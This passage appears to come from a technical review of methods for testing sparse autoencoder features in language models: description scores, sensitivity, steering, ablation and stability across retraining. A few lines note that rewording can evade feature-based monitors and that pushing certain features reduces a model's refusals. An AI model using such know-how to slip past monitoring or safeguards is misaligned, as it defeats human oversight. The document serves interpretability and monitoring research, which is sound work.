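In the "belt" case, clarity is low because most passages that a model writes about belts don't contain the idiom and so don't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity stay high, probably because belts of any kind are rare in the rest of the sample. A loose description therefore lowers these two scores only if the text it wrongly covers is common in the sample.

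The feature itself can also cause low clarity. Puri and colleagues describe a feature labelled "self" in object-oriented programming, which has a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81 but low clarity. The feature does not activate on some occurrences of "self". They conclude that the description leaves out part of the concept, but absorption could produce the same scores.

Sometimes the examples given to the describer don't contain the concept. Puri and colleagues split their text into sentences, which removed the line breaks. Their describer therefore got only unrelated examples of a feature that fires on line breaks, and it described the feature as mathematical expressions and numbers. Neuronpedia's examples did include line breaks, but its description, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong.

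FADE evaluates a description together with a feature, so low scores for one description don't show that the feature is bad. On a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from Neuronpedia had an average clarity of 0.43 and purity of 0.60. New descriptions by Puri and colleagues averaged 0.57 and 0.69, although the comparison favours the new descriptions because FADE had been used to improve the prompts that produced them. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, average clarity was lower, at 0.46 for the new descriptions and 0.29 for Neuronpedia's. Puri and colleagues suggest that features in wider dictionaries represent narrower concepts, which are harder to describe precisely.

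### Comparing several describers

If several describers fail on the same feature, the feature is more likely to be at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for comparing descriptions and tests it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every feature. Each description received detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, with Llama as the judge for the first two.

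DECODE also measures agreement among the describers. It splits their descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each describer has one vote, divided equally among its phrases. A group's votes count in full if it contains phrases from all three describers, at half value if from two, and not at all if from only one. The agreement score is the total divided by three. For example, suppose each describer writes two phrases, worth half a vote each. If one group has a phrase from each describer and another has a phrase from each of two describers, the score is (1.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67.

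Three researchers with experience in interpretability used the interface for about two hours each. They first compared pairs of features with similar decoder directions, looking for concepts that the dictionary had divided arbitrarily. For the remaining features, they decided whether each description matched the activating examples. When one didn't match, they decided whether the describers had missed a pattern or there was no pattern. A classifier trained on their labels then labelled the features they hadn't read.

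| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy | The examples share no pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared spelling or word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
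| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, describers missed a pattern in only 5–9% of features, so better descriptions would fix few of the failures. But each expert gave a final label by hand to just 85–106 features, and the classifier supplied more than 99% of the labels in these counts.

### How reliable the DECODE labels are

Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one author labelled the set independently, without seeing the experts' labels. The author settled the final labels after consulting the model's reasons, so the reference set reflects one person's reading of the categories.

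They measured agreement with the reference set by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories and so gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

| Source of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Score and similarity thresholds, without experts | 0.36 |
| One expert, all labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
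| Two experts pooled | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Pooling helped mostly because it replaced the classifier's labels with another expert's hand labels, for a net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting added only nine. The pooled result of 0.62 is about as good as a single expert's hand labels, so it is better evidence for reading more features by hand than for having several people read each one.

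The thresholds and the experts made opposite mistakes. The thresholds correctly classified 84% of the well-explained features in the reference set but only 10% of the noisy ones, and labelled 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The experts correctly classified 67–87% of the noisy features but only 55–75% of the well-explained ones.

The threshold for a well-explained feature was an average score of 0.35, where guessing gives 0.5. It was lenient because it was meant to choose features for inspection, which may explain why some of the noisy features passed. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to keep features because of their scores alone.

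The estimate that 43–46% of features are noisy is much less secure. The experts disagreed mainly over how strict to be in separating well-explained features from noisy ones, and their low recognition of well-explained features suggests they were often too strict. The classifier's labels were poor on the reference set, but that set included many ambiguous features because the interface deliberately showed them to the experts, so the labels may be better elsewhere. DECODE also has no category for polysemantic features or for features best defined by their effect on the model's output, so it probably counts some of those as noisy. All the results come from one dictionary.

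Reading the descriptions first caused some errors. One expert saw that the describers agreed on "missing" for a feature, looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert then looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the descriptions. The same expert reversed two other decisions in the same way, so the evidence is limited to three cases from one person. The other two experts formed a hypothesis from the examples first and made no such errors.

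### Accurate descriptions that hide a problem

A description can match a feature's examples without revealing that the feature is faulty. In the DECODE study, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another fired only on "state". Both descriptions were accurate, but the first feature seemed to fire on every "sta" word except "state". An expert noticed this gap by comparing the two features' examples and labelled the pair as incoherent splitting. Absorption left a similar gap in the "starts with S" feature.

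The same description may also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 hand-labelled features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Of these, 82% shared their exact label with at least one other feature, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". The annotators sometimes wrote more specific notes, for example that a feature fired in algebra or in scientific text.

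This overlap is less serious than it sounds, because the 101 features come from two models and many layers, and different layers can represent the same concept. But some labels were repeated within a single layer, where ten features were labelled "she" and nine were labelled "he". Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because the label "plural nouns" could score well for every feature that fires on plural nouns.

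McCann proposes a test that uses pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage activates the feature but not a similar feature, and the other does the reverse. The judge uses the description to choose the passage that activates the feature. If the description fits both features equally well, the judge would be right about half the time. McCann has not yet run the test and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as a detection score, so it is best kept for features whose exact identity matters.

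### Redescribing a feature before rejecting it

A researcher with a low-scoring feature can start by changing the examples used to generate its description. The food feature needed only its strongest examples, but another feature studied by Paulo and colleagues needed examples from across the whole range of activation strengths. The description based on its strongest examples covered buffers that separate or protect things and had a detection score of 0.74. The description based on the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and its score was 0.93. It therefore makes sense to try both kinds of sample and test the two descriptions on the same new passages.

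The next step is to use a second describer, preferably a stronger one. On Gemma 2 2B features, Puri and colleagues found that descriptions by GPT-4o had an average clarity of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for those by Llama 3.1 8B. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 50 raised clarity less, from 0.56 to 0.60.

Two models can also check each other's descriptions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote descriptions and judged the other's. The test passages came from different articles than the examples used for writing. Some passages on which the feature was silent were random, while on others a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. These near misses help catch descriptions that are too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) points out that automatic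 descriptions tend to have this flaw.

If the new descriptions also fail, the researcher should look for a spelling pattern. One of the DECODE experts found these easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, and describers often miss them too. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia described as negative contractions ending in "n't", but that fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". Another feature was described as being about land habitats and animals, but it responded to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it.

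SAGE finds such errors by experiment. GPT-5 writes four candidate descriptions of a feature and text to test each one. SAGE then measures the feature's activation on that text and accepts, rejects or revises the description. To compare the results with Neuronpedia's descriptions, Han and colleagues wrote new text from each description and measured how often it activated the feature. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate was 0.12 for Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.67 for SAGE's.

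The comparison covered only ten features per layer and tested descriptions on the same kind of task that SAGE uses to revise them. SAGE's descriptions improved less at predicting activations on existing text, and in one layer they didn't improve at all. In two layers of Qwen3-4B, text written from the revised descriptions still activated the feature less than 30% of the time, so repeated revision doesn't produce a good description for every feature.

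If a description may have missed the context a feature depends on, the opposite check is to keep the word and change its surroundings. SAGE tested a feature for locks in computer code with the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not fire. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that the changes should suit the feature, since a feature for a grammatical pattern should still fire when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not.

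Comparing the detection and fuzzing scores can help decide which check to try first. Kim and colleagues suggest that high detection with low fuzzing means the description fits the context but misses the tokens. Low detection with high fuzzing may mean the description misses the context. For example, one description from Paulo and colleagues, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection.

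The last possibility to rule out is that the feature responds to several clear concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the feature's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. If the five descriptions are clear but unrelated, the feature is probably polysemantic rather than noisy. A feature that responds to a spelling pattern could also produce unrelated groups, since words with the same spelling pattern can appear in passages on different topics, so the spelling check should come first.

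A feature with five descriptions has five chances to score well by luck. In the PRISM study's test on GPT-2 XL neurons, the best description of each neuron had an average AUC of 0.85. When the study randomly reassigned the descriptions to other neurons, the best of the five still averaged 0.65, whereas a single random description would score about 0.5. A feature's best score should therefore be compared with the best score from five descriptions chosen at random from other features.

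The feature itself becomes the most likely cause only if capable describers fail with both kinds of sample, the spelling and context checks find nothing, and the groups of examples are also incoherent. Even then, the label "noisy" should be provisional if the sample was small or left out some kinds of text. The line-break feature, for example, would have failed all these checks on text without line breaks.

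## Testing readable features for missed cases and for effects on the model

A feature can have coherent examples and an accurate description and still be a poor tool. Its examples show neither the cases it misses nor its effect on the model's output. Checking for missed cases requires testing the feature on new text, and checking for effects requires changing the model's activations.

### Measuring sensitivity

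A feature whose examples are all harmful requests may still fire on only a small fraction of harmful requests. To test for this, Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens of text for 15 passages on which the feature fires. They take the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They cut each passage to the firing token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then reads them and writes ten new passages with the same pattern and about the same variety. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

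GPT-4.1-mini writes the new passages without a description of the feature. If it had a description that was too broad, it would write passages on which the feature should not fire, and the test would count these as misses. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. FADE's clarity score has this weakness because it relies on a description.

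Tian and colleagues applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features tested, 82 (6%) were highly interpretable but had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those scored 0.2 or less. Readable features that miss many cases are therefore uncommon, but the usual scores don't reveal them. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with interpretability (0.24), and hardly at all with firing frequency or similarity to the nearest decoder direction.

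Ten passages per feature are enough to estimate average sensitivity across many features, but not to judge a single feature. If a feature fires on 5 of 10 passages, the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity is about 0.19 to 0.81. If it fires on 25 of 50, the interval narrows to about 0.36 to 0.64.

The test also depends on the new passages being good imitations of a feature's real examples. Annotators, including members of the team, judged 102 passages without knowing their origin. Of the 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from its real examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the passages that did activate the feature as indistinguishable. Most of the misses in this check were therefore real failures of the feature, though the check covered only highly interpretable features.

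The lowest sensitivity scores are worth rechecking. Eight features had a sensitivity of 0 but an interpretability score above 0.9. For three of them, the new passages began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature, which may have left too little context before those words. Running the passages again with a sentence added in front would show whether this caused the zeros.

### What the filter leaves out, and the effect of width

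Before testing, Tian and colleagues filtered out 51% of the features in dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% in dictionaries of a million. They required each feature to have 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, which excluded rare features. They also required it to still fire on at least 90% of its own examples after these were shortened, because otherwise a miss might only mean that the passage was too short.

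In a separate collection of 112 smaller dictionaries, the filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features probably depend on long contexts and work well, while others may be unreliable. The test can't separate the two.

Among the remaining features, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in the dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cutoff and when they adjusted for firing frequency. Absorption is one likely cause, but sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka dictionaries. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity.

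### Rewording and small edits

A harder version of the test keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its words. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity as how often features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They used TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 and averaged the activation vectors over each text. Among features active on 0.5–5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as the number of active features, k, rose from 32 to 128. It hardly changed between dictionary widths of 3,072 and 12,288.

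The effect of k is the opposite of what Tian and colleagues found for L0, and the choice of examples may explain the difference. Tian and colleagues started mostly from passages on which the feature fired strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every feature in the top k, including those just above the cutoff. As k grows, the values around the cutoff get closer together, so a small change in wording can push a feature out. Features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. With k set to 128, one feature fell from 128th on the original text to 155th on the paraphrase.

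When a TopK feature misses a case, its value before the TopK step is worth checking, because a value just below the cutoff means the encoder still detected the pattern. Some misses on paraphrased text are correct, such as when the feature is for a specific word and the paraphrase leaves that word out.

Even an edit that keeps the key word can change which features fire. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five compatible adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the features that had been active on the noun. The researchers had expected those features to stay active and the adjectives to add a few more, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

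In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. This figure is approximate because it comes from applying one layer's autoencoder to the activations of earlier layers, which it was not trained on. Around 80% of these previously active features had values close to zero on the noun before the firing threshold was applied, and few were strongly negative, so the adjective had weakened the match without producing strong evidence against the concept.

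Absorption could cause such losses, but Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost features at broadly similar rates. Bolik and colleagues judged interference between overlapping directions too small to explain the losses alone. In an artificial model with known concepts, sufficiently wide dictionaries kept nearly all the expected features when two concepts occurred together, so the instability isn't inevitable.

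Some of the loss may be legitimate. For example, a feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. The lost features were also slightly less interpretable than those that stayed. The 20–60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a clearly described feature fails. To test a single feature, a researcher can make a few dozen edits that leave the described concept intact and count how many switch the feature off.

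### Silencing, amplifying and reading promoted tokens

A researcher can silence a feature by subtracting its contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation vector and running the later layers on the result. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses this method because it has no intervention strength to tune. A researcher can also replace the activation vector with a reconstruction in which fᵢ is zero. The fair comparison is then with the unedited reconstruction, as in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), because a comparison with the original model would mix the feature's effect with the effect of reconstruction error.

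To amplify a feature, the researcher adds αdᵢ to the activation vector, where α is the strength. Arad and colleagues set α to a chosen factor times the largest value of any feature on the prompt. Silencing a feature has an effect only where the feature fires, so it tests whether the model relies on the feature there. Amplifying can be done on any text and tests what the feature can cause. FADE's faithfulness score is a version of this test.

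Reading a feature's promoted tokens is cheaper still, and gives a guess about the effect that amplifying can then check.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues call a feature whose activating tokens match its promoted tokens an *input feature*, and one with a high output score an *output feature*. To calculate the output score, they amplify the feature by a factor of 10 on the prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of its 20 promoted tokens. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

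(1 − r/V) · p

with and without amplification, and subtract. The first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, between the early input features and the late output features, most features had low input and output scores. Few features in any layer scored highly on both, and those that did tended to produce words that often accompany the concept. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

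Filtering by output score improved steering. Using only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average number of promoted tokens in a generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. The comparison is partly circular because the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench provides a more independent test. In this benchmark, a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, fluency and following instructions. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published results for sparse autoencoders, but the gain over their own unfiltered run was smaller. Requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the rating from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. Prompting the model scored about 1.07 in both comparisons.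 The filtered ratings also leave out concepts for which no feature passed.

Interpretability scores are a weak substitute for testing effects. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 dictionaries on three models and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance, meaning that the more interpretable of two dictionaries steered better about 65% of the time. They then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens, which improved steering by about 53% over selecting by the output score. They kept the best-performing subset for each dictionary, though, which probably inflates the gain. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance disappeared.

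*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour doesn't give the best steering.

### Noisy inputs with a clear effect

A feature that earlier tests would label noisy can still have a clear effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B whose description had a detection score of only 0.6. Amplifying the feature makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires in contexts where such a word is likely to come next, and these contexts need not resemble one another. The effect can be described in one phrase, but describing the contexts would require explaining how the model predicts the word.

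*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) builds descriptions from such effects. One method gives a language model the 50 tokens that the decoder direction most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. One feature in the paper fires on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. A reader would need both facts to infer phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

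One study tested each description by generating text while amplifying the feature and, separately, two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time when the description was based on examples that activate the feature, and 57% when it was based on the tokens the feature promotes. Descriptions based on activating examples were usually better at predicting where a feature fires, and descriptions based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

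Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and unrelated for 13%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the concept. All the descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

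The tokens a feature promotes can help find inputs that activate it, even if it seems dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from these tokens for features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% in MLP layers. In 73% of the successful cases, a start marker and one other token were enough. These features can therefore fire, but the prompts are too unusual to show that the features matter in ordinary text.

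If a feature's examples look incoherent, researchers should check how it affects the model's output before calling it noisy. They can read the tokens it promotes, then look at the word that *follows* each firing in the examples. If those words share a theme, amplifying the feature on neutral prompts should produce the same theme. Features for things like position in a text will still look meaningless, since no list of tokens describes them.

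Such effects have to be judged at comparable strengths, because with enough amplification almost any feature makes the model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at strengths that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount. They score each description by how much more likely a judge finds it after reading the amplified text.

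### Why an intervention may seem to do nothing

Silencing a feature can have little effect even if the feature matters, because other parts of the model can compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that a few neurons often account for most of the compensation within a layer.

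Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation is already present in the intact model and isn't a reaction to damage. Some later components, which they call counterweights, oppose an earlier component even when nothing has been disabled. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 2. Disabling the component removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 3. If the counterweight subtracted 4.5, the score would fall by only 0.5, and the component would look almost useless.

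They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by changing the strength of one or two important neurons step by step. Of the 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those were counterweights. The result supports their account for one task, but it concerns neurons and attention components, not autoencoder features. *The Hydra Effect* left open whether those features behave the same way.

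A feature may also have a simpler kind of backup, in which a near-duplicate feature or the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct adds the same direction. One check is to silence the feature together with its closest neighbours and see whether the effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies the same idea to whole circuits, removing the main circuit to reveal components that had seemed unimportant.

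An intervention that is too weak can also hide an effect. Silencing a feature removes only what it was contributing, so the test should use passages where the feature fires strongly. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest strength at which amplifying a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, most features needed strengths between 2 and 10, and 12% didn't reach the target even at 20. In layer 36 of the larger Gemma 2 9B, 46% didn't reach it. These features still affected the model, since pushing them in the opposite direction at a strength of 20 substantially reduced refusals.

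Testing several strengths is safer than using one very high strength, because the text breaks down when a feature is amplified too much. Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24% of outputs at layer 20 as degenerate. It is safer to start low for features with close neighbours in decoder direction, which tended to need less amplification, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55 in one layer. Khan and colleagues suggest that amplifying one feature also amplifies its neighbours, in which case the effect may be larger but less specific to the feature.

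### Which failures matter for monitoring and steering

A feature's effect on the output hardly matters for monitoring, which only uses the feature's value. Missed cases hardly matter for steering by amplification, because you set the value by hand. Both matter for steering by silencing, which has to change the output and can't suppress a concept on text where the feature doesn't fire.

| Failure | Monitoring | Amplifying | Silencing |
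|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity | Serious: cases go undetected | Minor | Serious: the concept survives on missed cases |
| Drops out under rewording | Serious: rephrasing can evade the monitor | Minor | Serious, for the same reason |
| Fires on unrelated text | Serious, especially for rare concepts | Minor | Serious: unrelated text changes too |
| No effect when amplified at several strengths | Minor | Disqualifying | Not decisive: silencing needs its own test |
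| Promotes something other than its description | Minor | Serious: the output moves in the wrong direction | A warning to check side effects |
| A duplicate or other backup carries the same concept | Minor if the feature catches all cases | Minor | Serious: silencing one feature isn't enough |

If a feature will be used as a monitor, the number of test passages should depend on how much harm a miss would do. When a feature fires on all ten new passages, the 95% lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is only about 0.74, so it could still miss a quarter of the cases. Showing with the same confidence that it misses no more than 1% would take about 300 passages without a miss, and they would need to include the kinds of rewording that the monitor will be used on.

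## Retraining and random controls

A feature that has passed every test so far may still depend on the random values its autoencoder started from. Retraining from different starting values shows whether the feature reappears. Random controls check whether features can score well on the usual tests even when there is little to find. Researchers train an autoencoder on an untrained model, or fix part of the autoencoder at random values, and then run the same tests.

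### Matching features across dictionaries

Autoencoders learn their features in no particular order, so feature 500 in one dictionary usually has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Researchers therefore pair each feature with the one in the other dictionary whose decoder direction is most similar, and count the pair as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

Random directions in activation space are nearly perpendicular, so chance almost never produces a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. But 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for calling two features the same. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees, at which each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length.

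A feature's *reappearance rate* is the share of retrained dictionaries that contain a match for it. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of a match in all N extra runs is pᴺ. A feature that reappears half the time therefore has a one-in-four chance (0.5²) of a match in both of two extra runs.

| True reappearance rate | Matches in 2 of 2 runs | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
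| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

If a feature reappears in both of two retraining runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would reappear in more than 22% of runs. To conclude that it would reappear in more than 95%, we would need to find it in all of 59 runs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each dictionary, so 59 such runs would take about a month on one processor. Two misses are also ambiguous, because a feature that reappears half the time will be absent from both runs a quarter of the time.

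The runs must also start from different random values. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. This may partly explain any matches between features in those dictionaries.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition of a match. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

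Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for one layer of Llama 3 8B also appeared in a second training run. For a 32,768-feature dictionary on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% did. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. This share fell slowly as more dictionaries were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. A tenth dictionary would therefore probably still contain many features that the first nine lack.

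Features found in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but some unmatched features were also easy to describe. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The feature assigned to it in another run fires on characters inside longer words. A single run can evidently miss an easily described feature that another run finds.

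Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason features fail to come back after retraining. Allowing more active features generally reduces absorption, but in these experiments it also reduced the share of features that came back. Widening the dictionary also reduced this share, while training for longer increased it. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features with one another than TopK autoencoders did, which helps explain why earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared.

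### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappeared across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, and looked for each feature in the other 95 runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

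The average reappearance rate was about 75%, which is the figure comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%. It is probably higher because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a narrower dictionary. If a feature in a dictionary like theirs reappeared in two extra runs, the chance that it is stable would rise from about half to roughly 60–80%. The other features that reappeared in both runs would have middling reappearance rates.

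Stable features fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. According to descriptions written by the language model Qwen3-32B, unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and stable ones to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

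These differences are of limited use for judging a single feature. The GPT-5 test had equal numbers of stable and unstable features, but real dictionaries contain far more stable ones. Among the well-described features, about 740 stable and 400 unstable ones had "substring" in their descriptions, so a feature described this way was still more likely to be stable. More than 1,000 unstable features had detection scores above 0.7, so a good description doesn't guarantee stability either.

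The researchers then silenced random groups of features, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This more than offset the difference in frequency, since stable features fire about 2.4 times as often. Silencing the unstable features still barely reduced the explained variance, and it damaged the model's next-token predictions much less than silencing the stable ones did. Unstable features therefore contribute little as a group, although a particular one could still matter on the few tokens where it fires.

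### What unstable features have in common

Unstable features are not simply noise, because different runs place them in a similar part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions fills by its *effective rank*:

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder directions, divided by the sum of all singular values. If the directions are spread equally over n perpendicular axes, the effective rank is n. The effective rank of the unstable features was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activation vectors, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. The main axes of one run's unstable features fitted the unstable features of other runs almost as well as those runs' own axes did.

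In an artificial example, the researchers built vectors of 32 numbers from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well, so which set the autoencoder learns depends on the random start. A feature may therefore be unstable because the model spreads a concept over a region.

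The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. Even 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, which is hardly a narrow region, and dictionaries trained on the same activations would share some of their main axes anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

### How design and training affect stability

The type of autoencoder makes a large difference. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2, all with 16,384 features.

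| Autoencoder | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. BatchTopK gave almost the same results as TopK. The more stable types in the table usually had worse reconstruction, so choosing an autoencoder by explained variance alone can favour less reproducible features.

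Stability also varied between layers and models. In TopK dictionaries of the same width, 22% of features were unstable in layer 4 of GPT-2, compared with 3% in layer 10 and 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. In one wide dictionary for Pythia-160M, 47% were unstable. A feature's failure to reappear is therefore a worse sign in a dictionary where nearly all the others do. Longer training reduced instability at first, but about 8% of features in the main GPT-2 setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

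Researchers who need more stable features can combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of different dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Its average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove a chosen concept by silencing features. This training also made some features less stable.

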